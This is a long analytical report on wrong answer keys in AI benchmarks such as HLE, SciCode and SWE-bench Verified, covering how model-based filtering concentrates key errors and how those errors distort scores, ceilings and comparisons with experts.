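These scores also show how many questions the team changed in a way that could affect marking. If the other questions stayed the same, the revised questions' share of the test equals the overall gain divided by the gain on those questions. For GPT-5.2 that share is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, and the scores of four of the other six models give the same result. The team changed the question or the answer in about a quarter of the test, far less than the 73% that it did not keep.

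GPT-5.2's score rose by ten points, so at least 10% of the questions went from marked wrong to marked right. If the repairs are correct, the model originally lost marks on those questions because the key was wrong or the question was faulty. The true share of flawed questions is probably higher, since GPT-5.2 still fails almost half of the revised questions and some of those had faults too.

Faulty keys also made the models look more overconfident than they were. In HLE, each model states how confident it is in its answers, and the calibration error measures the gap between that confidence and the share of its answers marked correct. A model that confidently gives a correct answer but is marked wrong will therefore look badly calibrated. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on the revised questions and from 45 to 36 on all questions. The organisers had presented high calibration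 errors in *Nature* as a sign that models fail to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but faulty keys caused part of the measured error.

#### How far to trust the repairs

Alibaba's team corrected a test on which Alibaba's own models compete. The results don't obviously favour Qwen, whose gains are in the middle of the range. This comparison is less reliable than it should be, because the paper lists the same original scores for Qwen3-Max and Claude Opus 4.5, 30.00% on all questions and 14.20% on the revised ones. Both scores are unlikely to match by chance, so one row may be a copying mistake. There are other small slips in the paper, which announces eight models but tabulates seven and gives some gains in its text that differ from those in its table.

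The use of AI models in the repairs is a more serious problem. In Zhai and colleagues' published instructions, a model read the question, the old key and earlier models' answers, then proposed the correct answer. In two other steps, a model chose among candidate repairs and a model audited the result. The team says that human experts made the final decisions and treated the models' output only as supporting evidence. Even so, experts who see several models' answers may be influenced by them, and the new key would then agree with models partly because models helped write it.

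The last column of the score table shows that every model did at least as well on the repaired questions as on the unchanged ones, and the weaker models did far better. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on the repaired questions and only about 24% on the unchanged ones. This pattern would appear if the repaired keys had drifted towards the models' answers.

HLE's model filtering would produce it too. An easy question with a wrong key could pass the filter because models' answers did not match the key, and it becomes easy again once somebody corrects the key. The unchanged questions also include most of the uncertain ones, and wrong keys among those would lower the scores on the unchanged set. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but specialists who had not seen any model's answers could do so by solving a sample of the repaired questions.

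HLE-Verified's experts were mostly researchers who held or were studying for master's degrees or doctorates in the right broad field. The procedure does not let a question's author reply, and in that respect it is closer to FutureHouse's audit than to the organisers' review. Some of its corrections probably replaced a right answer that only the author could have defended.

### Why the rates differ

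| Review | Questions covered | What counts | Who decides | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, agent | 321 in chemistry and biology, without images | Agent finds a conflict with the literature | Software | 53.3% |
| FutureHouse, experts | Sample of 150 from the same field | Peer-reviewed work directly contradicts the answer | Specialists | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues, whole test | Sample of 200 or 300, all subjects | Estimated expert disagreement after discussion | Reviewers or students, organisers, author | 15.4% |
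| Phan and colleagues, subset | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement after discussion | Several reviewers, with author's reply | about 18% |
| Phan and colleagues, same subset | Biology, chemistry and health | One reviewer objects | Any one reviewer | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues, answers | Biology and medicine questions not kept unchanged | Keyed answer is invalid | Experts, with help from models | 38.2% |
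| Zhai and colleagues, type of defect | Answer defects in revised biology and medicine questions | Answer is plainly wrong | Experts, with help from models | 97.2% |
| Zhai and colleagues, whole test | All subjects, without images | Question or answer changed | Experts, with help from models | about 26% (calculated) |

The denominator matters most for the 38.2%, which leaves out the biology and medicine questions that the team accepted. If the team accepted 27% of biology and medicine questions, the same share as for questions in general, then about 28% of all biology and medicine answers were invalid. If it accepted half of them, the figure would be 19%. The 97.2% is a share of defects, so the number of questions with a defect can't be worked out from it.

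The reviews defined errors differently, which raises some rates and lowers others. FutureHouse required a direct conflict with published work, which should exclude answers that are only hard to confirm, but its examples include questions with loose wording or missing evidence. The organisers counted disagreement, which can arise from an ambiguous question as well as from a wrong key. Zhai and colleagues labelled questions and answers separately, so their 38.2% is the closest to a rate of wrong keys, provided their experts were right.

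FutureHouse's figure was 29% and the organisers' was 18%. Differences in the number of reviewers and the rules for settling disputes explain most of this gap. If one reviewer's objection is enough to count a question, the organisers' figure rises to 25%. Sampling error could explain the remaining four points, as could the health questions that only the organisers included.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that about 18% to 30% of the chemistry and biology questions in the original HLE have faulty keys. The lower figure assumes that authors were right whenever they persuaded their reviewers, and the upper figure assumes that lone objectors were usually right. Some of these faults are ambiguities or continuing disputes, so the share of keys that are actually wrong is probably somewhat lower.

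### Later versions of the test

Besides defending the exam against the criticism, the organisers used the *Nature* version of their paper to promise HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version of the exam with corrections and new questions. They have since launched it. Regular updates can remove wrong keys, but anyone reporting a score must then state which version it comes from, because a model can gain several points from corrections alone, as the HLE-Verified scores show.

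On 22 September 2026 the organisers also released HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 of the original questions. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2% on it, so at most about a fifth of the answer keys can be wrong, unless the model gave some of the same wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now includes HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the original HLE among its legacy tests.

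After HLE's first release, the organisers accepted thousands of late submissions and used them to form a second private set. They reviewed each submission by hand and describe the new questions as similar in difficulty and quality to the first ones. If that is right, this set began with a similar share of faulty keys, and FutureHouse and Alibaba could not check for them.

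## How wrong keys get past expert writers and reviewers

Specialists wrote HLE's questions and people with graduate degrees reviewed them, yet roughly 18% to 30% of the chemistry and biology questions have faulty keys. Carelessness probably explains only a small part of this. The organisers accepted questions on which AI models' answers differed from the key, and a wrong key easily produces such a difference.

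### One question's route into the exam

The question about opened ampules went through every stage of selection with "one hour" as its key, which FutureHouse believes is wrong. Its writer entered the competition for prizes of up to $5,000 by submitting it.

The submission platform first put each question to AI models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists six models for questions without images: four from OpenAI, plus Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A question with a short exact answer passed only if all six gave an answer other than the key. On a multiple-choice question, one model could match the key, since it might have guessed. The ampule question lists no options, so under these rules none of the six models answered "one hour". If FutureHouse is right, some of them may have given the correct answer, to use the drug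 at once, and the platform would have marked them wrong.

This step could have exposed the wrong key. A teacher who finds that six good students disagree with the answer key will usually check the key, especially if the students agree with each other. On HLE's platform, a question was ready to submit when the models disagreed with its key. When a model matched the key through faulty reasoning, the guidelines encouraged the writer to change the question, for example by altering the number of options. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions, or 19%, passed.

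One to three human reviewers then read each question, graded it and suggested improvements. Phan and colleagues told them that questions should have a precise and objectively correct answer, but did not require them to verify an explanation if this would take more than five minutes.

This was probably the best chance to catch the ampule key, because the explanation cited its source, the United States Pharmacopeia. But a reviewer would have had to find the right chapter and notice that the one-hour limit applies to vials, which could easily take longer than five minutes. The time limit was understandable, because checking 13,000 explanations at an hour each would take one person more than six years of full-time work.

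The reviews left about 6,000 candidates. The organisers and expert reviewers chose the 2,500 public questions and a private set from those rated good or outstanding. They were unlikely to notice a wrong key at this stage because the rules still did not require anyone to solve the question. A surprising answer may have made a question look better. Students did solve questions in full during the audits before release, but the audits covered only two samples of 200 questions each, so most of the exam was not checked this way.

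After the release, Scale AI announced a bounty for the first person to report each significant error. The organisers also looked for questions that a model could answer only with web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. This keeps the exam from becoming a test of search skills. But a key that is easy to find online is also easy to confirm, so the remaining questions were, on average, harder to check.

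### Why filtering concentrates wrong keys

The yeast dilution question from the beginning of this report shows the problem. If its key is 10, the models answer correctly and the platform rejects the question as too easy. If the writer enters 9 by mistake, the models still answer 10, and the question looks hard.

Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. The models answer 80% of the 950 valid questions correctly, which leaves 190. They match none of the 50 wrong keys, so all of those questions stay in. The filter leaves 240 questions, and 50 of them (21%) have wrong keys, up from 5% before filtering. In general:

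*w* = *b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*))

Here *b* is the share of submissions with a wrong key, *a* is the share of valid submissions that the models answer correctly, and *w* is the share of surviving questions with a wrong key. If a question survives only when several models all answer it incorrectly, *a* includes every valid question that at least one of them answers correctly, so adding a model can raise *a* but not lower it.

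| Submissions with a wrong key (*b*) | *w* if *a* = 50% | *w* if *a* = 80% | *w* if *a* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 9% | 17% |
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 34% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 53% |

Better models also raise *a*. If test makers keep filtering with the newest models, the share of wrong keys in their tests will therefore grow, even if writers make mistakes at the same rate every year.

The formula assumes that every question with a wrong key survives filtering, but a question drops out if a model makes the same mistake as the writer, because the model's answer then matches the key. If only a share *c* of wrong-key questions survives, *b* becomes *bc* in both places in the formula. With *b* at 5%, *a* at 80% and *c* at 50%, the share of wrong keys after filtering is 12% instead of 21%. Filtering still raises the share of wrong keys on average whenever wrong-key questions survive more often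 than valid ones.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with the object shown. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation photographs twice, so Guo could select the ones that models fail and count the wrong labels among them. By the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The rate is 28% among the quarter of the photographs that one common model fails, and 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 models in the main comparison fail. The older relabelling gives higher rates but the same pattern.

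A typical single model let through only about half of the wrong labels, and Guo's totals imply that about a fifth got past all 66 models. But fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled photographs got past all 66, so wrong labels were still overrepresented among the survivors. A wrong ImageNet label often names something that resembles the real object, and many of the models were trained on ImageNet labels. A model may be less likely to reproduce an error in a science key by chance, in which case *c* would be higher.

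#### What this implies for HLE

Guo also writes the rule in a form that needs only the share of questions that pass the filter, *f*:

*w* = *bc* / *f*

About 13,000 of HLE's 70,000 attempts passed, so *f* is 0.19. If every wrong key survived, filtering multiplied the share of wrong keys by 5.4. Writers who made mistakes in 3% to 6% of their submissions would then have produced the 18% to 30% error rates found in chemistry and biology. If half the wrong keys survived, writers would have had to make mistakes twice as often.

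This calculation is rough because it applies the pass rate for all subjects to two of them, counts several versions of one question as separate attempts, and doesn't account for anything the reviewers removed. The measured rates also include some ambiguous and disputed questions. Even so, HLE's writers need not have been unusually careless.

Filtering also selects ambiguous and disputed questions. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that using stronger models to filter language tests selected examples on which human annotators agreed less. The researchers could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

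#### When models make the same mistakes

Models often make the same mistakes, so the number of models in a filter can be misleading. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared mistakes are more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Four of HLE's six models came from OpenAI, so the filter probably removed fewer valid questions than six unrelated models would have.

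HLE's filter removes some wrong keys that come from common misconceptions, because it rejects an exact-answer question if even one model gives the same answer as the writer. The wrong keys that get through are more likely to come from unusual mistakes, such as a copying error or a misread source. An auditor who knows only a field's common misconceptions could miss them.

### What makes biology keys fragile

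Checking an answer key in biology often requires finding out what somebody observed and under what conditions, whereas a mathematician can check one by reworking the problem.

The faults that Zhai and colleagues found in HLE fit this difference. Among the questions they revised, 95% of the wording faults in computer science were problems of notation, formatting or terminology, while the most common wording fault in biology and medicine was a false factual premise, at 33%. Of the biology and medicine questions that the team did not accept at first, 66% had an invalid explanation, but only 38% had an invalid answer. A bad explanation alone therefore doesn't show a reviewer that the key is wrong.

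That evidence often depends on details the question leaves out. Baker's yeast doubles in about 90 minutes in a rich medium with plenty of sugar, but takes longer in a minimal one. Whether it grows without added uracil, one of the building blocks of RNA, depends on the strain. Suppliers of the enzymes used to copy DNA recommend different temperatures for the same primers. A biologist who has used one strain and one supplier for years may not think to mention either, which leaves the question ambiguous. If the writer specifies a minimal medium but enters the familiar 90 minutes as the answer, the question has a key error.

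Official guidance changes too. In 2010 the American Heart Association changed the recommended order of resuscitation steps, putting chest compressions before opening the airway. A key based on an older textbook is now wrong, even though it was correct when it was written. Adding a date or an edition to the question prevents this if the writer checks the key against that edition.

Some of HLE's contributors based questions on their own unpublished experiments. These questions pass a model filter easily because models have had no chance to learn the answers. But an experiment's result may be caused by the laboratory's water supply or a mislabelled strain, and nobody can tell until another laboratory repeats it.

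"Best answer" questions also depend on the writer's judgement. Suppose a student spreads yeast on a plate and no colonies appear. The options are that the culture was dead, the incubator was off, or the student used a loop that was still hot. All three happen, and which is most likely depends on the laboratory. A specialist who has taught large classes may choose the hot loop, while one who works with old frozen stocks may choose the dead culture. Land and Bikel read flagged questions by hand and list questions with no stable best answer among the recurring sources of wrong labels they found.

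In the multiple-response format, which SecureBio's tests use, the writer doesn't have to rank the options but has more judgements to get right, and one misjudged statement makes the whole key wrong. If a writer misjudges 2% of statements, independently of each other, 8% of four-statement questions and 18% of ten-statement questions will have wrong keys. Reviewers can lower the 2% error rate by checking each statement separately, but skimming the question as a whole is unlikely to be enough.

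### Getting hard questions without the wrong keys

Test makers have a good reason to filter out questions that models can already answer. More than 80% of attempts to write an HLE question failed the model check, so without the filter such questions would have made up most of the exam. Leading models would have scored well from the start, and the exam would have been little use for comparing them.

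Filtering raises the share of wrong keys without creating any. In the example with 1,000 submissions, there are 50 wrong keys both before and after the filter, but they make up one in 20 of the submissions and about one in five of the questions that remain. The best time for careful checking is therefore after filtering, when there are fewer questions to read and each is more likely to have a wrong key. HLE's organisers did put human review after the filter, but they asked the reviewers to concentrate on other things.

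Guo's results suggest that careful checking leaves a smaller test that is still hard. Models outside the original comparison scored 22% on 5,735 photographs that most of the original models had got wrong. The same models scored 44% on the 444 of these photographs that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled object. Much of the apparent difficulty came from bad labels and cluttered pictures.

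AdVQA is a test whose questions about pictures were written to fool models. Its builders removed the questions that annotators judged invalid. Only 10.5% of its answers are disputed, compared with 19.2% in an ordinary collection of picture questions. Guo thinks the removal may explain the lower rate, but proposed this explanation only after seeing the result.

Researchers can run simple checks before asking an expert to review a key. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested whether a model's apparently wrong values became right after reordering them, changing a sign or converting a unit. A match after such a change suggests a fault in the data or the marking. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a check of statistics exams in which researchers went back to the original materials whenever at most one model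 had matched the key. They found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of one high school exam. Some of the other questions with very low scores were simply difficult, and some needed a picture or referred to another question.

Agreement among models is a reason to check a key, but not to replace it. On one of the environmental problems, 27 of 48 runs produced the same wrong value. If the test's makers had settled the answer by majority vote, they would have given a valid question a wrong key. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) describes the opposite mistake, which is using classifiers' failures to find and discard mislabelled examples. Discarding every question that models fail would remove most wrong keys, but it would also remove the hard questions.

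Blind solving can separate valid questions from those with wrong keys. A second specialist answers the question without seeing the key or the explanation. If the answer matches the key, the makers keep the question; if not, they send it to adjudication. Suppose 21% of the filtered questions have wrong keys. If the second specialist answers 65% of valid questions correctly and matches 5% of the wrong keys, only 2% of the matching questions have a wrong key. If specialists in the field share more misconceptions and match 20% of the wrong keys, the share rises to 8%.

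Blind solving also rejects 35% of the valid questions, because the specialist misses them. Adjudication can recover some of these, but it takes more expert time. Questions about one laboratory's unpublished results may have no qualified second solver, so a test maker who insists on blind solving has to give up most of them.

A test's makers could tie payment to the same check by holding back part of the writer's fee until an independent specialist reaches the same answer, and by paying reviewers for each error they confirm. Paying for agreement alone would attract easy questions, so the writer's fee should also depend on models failing the question. HLE's prizes went to the questions that the organisers ranked highest, so a writer had little prospect of earning more by spending another day confirming a key. Scale AI's bounty did pay for finding errors, but only after the questions were public.

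## What wrong keys do to scores, ceilings and comparisons with experts

Once wrong keys are in a test, they lower the scores of models that know the right answers and raise the scores of models that make the same mistakes as the question writers. A formula combines both effects:

*R* = (1 − *e*)*p* + *eq*

*R* is the reported score, meaning the share of a model's answers that match the key. *e* is the share of questions with a key error, *p* is the model's accuracy on the valid questions, and *q* is the chance that the model matches a wrong key. Rearranging the formula gives the true accuracy:

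*p* = (*R* − *eq*) / (1 − *e*)

Suppose a model scores 75% on a test where 18% of the keys are wrong, and its answers match 5% of the wrong keys. Those matches account for 0.9 points of its score, so the other 74.1 come from the 82% of questions with valid keys. Its true accuracy is therefore 74.1 / 82, or about 90%, which is 15 points higher than its score.

Auditors rarely measure *q*, but the correction depends more on *e*. In this example, true accuracy is 91% if *q* is zero and 85% if *q* is 30%. If *q* stays at 5% and *e* is between 10% and 25%, true accuracy could be between 83% and 98%.

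The formula leaves out grader errors, which also lower scores. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers an openly released model, describes one such error on SecureBio's tests. The instructions used a placeholder for the answer that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the marking program treated their answers as missing until Reflection AI removed the sign. Reflection AI also marks refusals as wrong on these tests, so *p* can understate what a model knows.

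### The highest score a model can reach

A model that answers every valid question correctly has a *p* of 1, so its expected score, the test's *ceiling*, is (1 − *e*) + *eq*. If 20% of the keys are wrong and *q* is 5%, the ceiling is 81%.

| Wrong keys (*e*) | Ceiling if *q* = 0 | Ceiling if *q* = 5% | Ceiling if *q* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.0% | 95.3% | 96.5% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 90.5% | 93.0% |
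| 20% | 80.0% | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| 30% | 70.0% | 71.5% | 79.0% |

A developer who promised extra safeguards for any model above 85% on the test with an 81% ceiling would never have to apply them, however capable its models became. Lowering the threshold to 75% would help only a little, because a model would still need a true accuracy of 92.5% to reach it.

Few test makers publish a ceiling. One exception is *TamilEOT* (2026), which describes a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. The paper estimates that 97.1% of the labels are right, and warns that a model scoring much higher would be matching the labellers' mistakes. Its best model scores 86%, so the paper can conclude that wrong labels are not what limits the model's score.

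The same reasoning also works in the other direction. True accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so any observed score limits how many keys can be wrong:

*e* ≤ (1 − *R*) / (1 − *q*)

If a model scores 75% and matches 5% of the wrong keys, at most 26% of the keys are wrong. The highest-scoring model gives the tightest limit. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, so at most 3.9% of that test's keys are wrong if the model matches 5% of the wrong keys, or 18.5% if it has memorized enough of the test to match 80% of them.

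Memorization is less of a worry on withheld tests, but scores on them are still too low for the limit to be very useful. Reflection AI ran 13 models on SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, and the best, Kimi K3, scored 59.3%. At that score, with a *q* of 5%, up to 43% of the keys could be wrong. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where the highest score was 61%, the limit is 41%. Both figures are upper limits, not estimates, and will fall if later models score higher.

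### How a shared ceiling hid progress on SciCode

SciCode is a set of research-level programming problems in mathematics and the natural sciences. By July 2026 its scores had almost stopped rising. The four best models on the public leaderboard scored between 58% and 60%, and GPT-5.6 Sol tied with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at 56%. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this plateau to faults in the test.

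They reworked all 65 problems used for scoring and dropped one that had no determinate answer. In the remaining 64 they found 262 defects, 192 of which could make a correct solution fail. Recognising 78% of those 192 required specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics. After the repairs, twelve models' scores rose from 45–60% to 84–98% on individual steps, and from 9–27% to 69–92% on whole problems.

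The rise was larger for whole problems because a model solves a problem only if its code passes every step. The defects that cause correct work to be rejected affected 54% of the steps but 91% of the problems.

Only 33 of the defects were key errors in the strict sense, meaning wrong reference answers. In the largest group, with 77 defects, the question left a convention open, such as a sign or the number at which counting starts, but the test accepted only one choice. A program can pass an ambiguous question by happening to use the expected convention, so *q* tends to be higher on such questions. In the original scores, ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro passed 17 of the 64 problems. Only 6 problems were free of these defects, so it must have passed at least 11 of the 58 defective ones, or 19%.

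The repairs also separated models that had looked almost equal. GPT-5.5 solved two more problems than DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview before the repairs and eight more after them. Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first place to sixth, but it had led by only one problem and was run only once on each version, so its first place may have been luck.

Hu and colleagues did all the reviewing themselves. Their repairs also added missing instructions to questions, which could have made some questions easier as well as fairer. They say they added only what a well-posed problem needs. For the four models they examined step by step, they traced each of the 164 newly passed steps to a recorded correction.

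The original faults also affect research that relies on SciCode's verdicts. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) used SciCode to measure how well an AI tool finds faulty scientific code. It acknowledges that SciCode may have rejected some correct code, which was then counted as faulty.

A cluster of similar scores does not prove that models have hit a ceiling. On the molecular biology test, Reflection AI found five models between 51.8% and 52.3%, but two others scored 59%, so 52% was not a ceiling. On the pathogen test, the five best models are within one percentage point of each other. That could be a ceiling or a coincidence, and outsiders cannot check the answer keys to find out.

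### Real mistakes among the faulty questions

When scores stop just short of 100%, people often blame the remaining errors on wrong keys. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* checked this assumption on fifteen older tests that leading models had nearly mastered. Researchers at MIT gave the questions to several models and read every question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong keys, removed badly written questions and called the revised tests "platinum" benchmarks.

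The assumption held for some tests but not others. Faulty questions caused 77% of the models' errors on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and 48% on GSM8K, but only 5% on MMLU's high school mathematics questions. Most of the early-2025 models still made mistakes on the cleaned tests. Three of them, when asked which of two events happened second, named the first event more than 85% of the time.

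The SVAMP results also give a rough value for *q*. The researchers found 30 faulty questions among 300, and cleaning the test reduced the average model's errors from 18.8 to 4.3. The average model had therefore lost about 14 or 15 marks on the faulty questions, so it matched the key on about half of them. Only three of the 30 simply had a wrong key. The rest were badly written, and a model can often guess what the writer meant.

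Models gained less from HLE's faulty questions. Before Zhai and colleagues revised those questions, each of the seven models they tested matched between 8% and 20% of the keys.

### Why models match wrong keys

A model that knows the right answer and has never seen the key should rarely match a wrong one. Guessing raises *q* on multiple-choice questions. If a model knows 60% of the answers on a four-choice test and guesses the rest, it will match about 10% of the wrong keys, while a model that knows every answer will match none. Wrong keys therefore lower the stronger model's score more and narrow the measured gap between the two.

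Shared sources also raise *q*. Any model that learned from the regulator's slide behind HLE's ampule question, for example, will probably match the key. If a writer makes a common mistake, most models may match the wrong key. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models shared mistakes so often that a majority vote among 15 of them scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

If the question writer's mistake is unusual, hardly any model will make the same one. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and the key gave another. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Questions like these lower every model's score by nearly the same amount, so they barely affect the ranking.

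*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) suggests that models can learn systematic mistakes from their training data. The researchers looked for wrong labels in ten widely used image, text and sound datasets. Software flagged suspect labels, and crowd workers confirmed about half of those they checked. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in ImageNet. When experts spent longer on a sample that included unflagged images, the estimate for ImageNet rose to nearly 20%.

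Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 image models, but the ranking on the mislabelled images alone nearly reversed. NASNet, a large model, matched the original wrong labels best and came 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. The reversal is partly expected, because a model that gives the wrong label for an image cannot also give the right one. But that does not explain why the larger models matched more of the wrong labels. ImageNet's training labels probably contain the same kinds of mistake, which larger models learn better, although Northcutt and colleagues did not establish the cause.

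Training on the test itself can raise *q* much further. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this for a set of 500 programming tasks, which are marked by running tests on the model's code. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. That is at least 16% of the whole set.

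GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter with a specific name that the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. If all 31 tasks were among the 82 flawed ones, the model's *q* was at least 38%, and the flawed tasks added about six points to its score.

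### When the better model gets the lower score

Differences in *q*, the share of wrong keys a model matches, can reverse a ranking. Suppose 20% of a test's keys are wrong. Model A is right on 90% of the valid questions and matches 30% of the wrong keys, perhaps because it trained on pages that contain the same mistakes. Model B is right on 95% of the valid questions and matches none of the wrong keys. Model A scores 78% and Model B scores 76%.

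- Model A scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%.
- Model B scores 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 0% = 76%.

In general, the more accurate model gets the lower score if its disadvantage in *q* is more than (1 − *e*) / *e* times its advantage in *p*. With 20% wrong keys, that multiple is 4, so Model A outscores Model B, despite Model B's five-point advantage, if it matches more than 20% of the wrong keys. With 5% wrong keys, the multiple is 19, and Model A would have to match more than 95% of them.

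Even a low error rate in the answer key can reverse the order of models that are almost equally accurate. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepSeek-R1, which jumped in the rankings on the revised GSM8K. Leading models all scored close to 95% on that test, so a few questions were enough to change their order.

Northcutt and colleagues tested how many wrong labels would mislead someone choosing between two image models. They randomly removed correctly labelled ImageNet pictures to raise the share of pictures with a correctable wrong label from 2.9%. When the share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 began to outscore the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, but ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original ones.

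Reversals are probably less common than misleading scores. Guo rescored 103 models on a collection of photographs chosen because models find them hard, accepting corrected labels as well as the originals. The best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, and about half of its original errors were on pictures with no correct label. The corrections changed the models' ranking less than their scores.

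### Errors in multiple-response questions

On SecureBio's multiple-response tests, one misjudged statement makes the whole key wrong. If the key is wrong for a share *s* of statements, independently of each other, the share of *n*-statement questions with a faulty key is:

*e* = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

| Statements with a wrong key (*s*) | Four-statement questions | Seven-statement questions | Ten-statement questions |
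|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| 3% | 11% | 19% | 26% |
| 5% | 19% | 30% | 40% |

If the key were wrong for 3% of statements, a test with equal numbers of questions of each length from four to ten statements would have faulty keys for 19% of its questions. If the test instead gave a mark for each statement, the same mistakes would lower the ceiling to 97%.

The format also keeps *q* low. To match a faulty key, a model has to get the same statement wrong as the writer did and give the key's answer on all the others. A model that is accurate on the subject will rarely do this, so the ceiling is close to 1 − *e*.

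Mistakes in the key may not be independent. A writer who misunderstands a technique may misjudge three statements about it in one question, so the same number of mistakes spoils fewer questions. SciCode shows this on a small scale. Its 64 problems average 4.5 steps, and 54% of the steps had defects. Defects spread evenly and independently would have affected about 97% of the problems, but the actual figure was 91%. Some of the difference may be because the problems vary in length.

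A test-taker's own mistakes compound in the same way, which helps explain why experts score so low on these tests. Somebody who judges 85% of statements correctly gets only about 32% of seven-statement questions right, so an expert baseline of 33% is not evidence of bad keys.

### Comparisons with experts

Test makers usually mark experts with the same key as models, so wrong keys affect both scores. If *p*ₘ and *q*ₘ are the model's values and *p*ₓ and *q*ₓ are the experts', the difference between their reported scores is:

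*R*ₘ − *R*ₓ = (1 − *e*)(*p*ₘ − *p*ₓ) + *e*(*q*ₘ − *q*ₓ)

If the model and the experts match wrong keys equally often, the second part is zero. The comparison then ranks them correctly but understates the gap. With 20% wrong keys, a true lead of 25 points appears as 20.

Large gaps remain even if *q* differs between models and experts. On the molecular biology test, Kimi K3's 59.3% is 26 points above the expert figure of 33%. For wrong keys alone to produce that gap, more than a quarter of the keys would have to be wrong, even if the model matched all of them and the experts matched none. The test is private, so a model could hardly have learned so many of its wrong answers. Wrong keys are therefore a poor explanation for the leading models' advantage over experts on this test.

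The comparison has other weaknesses. According to Zhang et al., the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. Reflection AI says that each expert on the molecular biology test answered only a subset of questions that matched their expertise, while the models answered all 200. If wrong keys are concentrated in a few subfields, *e* could differ for each expert and for the models.

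Small gaps are much less reliable. Experts often learned from the same textbooks as the question writers, so they may share the writers' mistakes. Suppose experts answer 85% of the valid questions correctly and match 30% of the wrong keys, while a model answers 90% correctly and matches none. If 20% of the keys are wrong, the experts score 74% and the model 72%. A company that tightens its safeguards only when a model outscores experts would wait too long.

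Corrections can also make a comparison between models and experts unfair. If a test's makers correct the key and then test new models, they should regrade the experts' saved answers with the corrected key. Otherwise only the new models benefit from the corrections.

Experts' scores are not a fair baseline if their answers helped decide which questions were included. The expert checkers' scores on GPQA Diamond, for example, are high because questions were chosen partly on whether the checkers had answered them correctly.

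### Key errors and sampling error

Safety reports often give a 95% interval around a score, but the interval does not account for wrong keys. Meta says the intervals in its report combine uncertainty from the limited number of questions and from variation in a model's answers between runs. Wrong keys are a separate problem because they push scores in the same direction every time.

A score of 75% on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points from the limited number of questions, which gives an interval of 69% to 81%. If 18% of the keys are wrong, the model's true accuracy is about 90%, well outside that interval. With 2,000 questions of the same quality, the interval would narrow to between 73% and 77% and still exclude the true accuracy. Running the model three times, as Reflection AI did, averages out some of the variation in its answers but doesn't reduce the error from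 wrong keys, because every run is scored against the same ones.

Correcting for wrong keys shifts the interval and widens it, because the formula divides by 1 − *e*. In this example, the interval changes from 69% to 81% to between 83% and 98%. The corrected interval still treats *e* and *q* as known, but experts usually estimate *e* by reading a sample of the questions.

The experts can also be wrong. The MIT researchers compared their corrections with those of MMLU-Redux on 100 high school mathematics questions. The two teams disagreed on only one question, where an MMLU-Redux annotator had replaced a correct key with a wrong one.

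## Science tests with unpublished keys that outsiders solved again

Outsiders can check a test without seeing its answer key by solving the questions themselves. A team led from Yale University did this with CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems whose official solutions are private. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose published score was 32.3%, scored 82.6% on most of the same problems when marked against solutions by the team's physicists.

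### An audit of six physics tests

CritPt was one of six tests in the audit. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw on existing exercises and exams. Specialists wrote the questions for the other three: CritPt, the physics part of HLE, and CMT-Benchmark (which covers the theory of solids and similar matter). The auditors left out questions with images.

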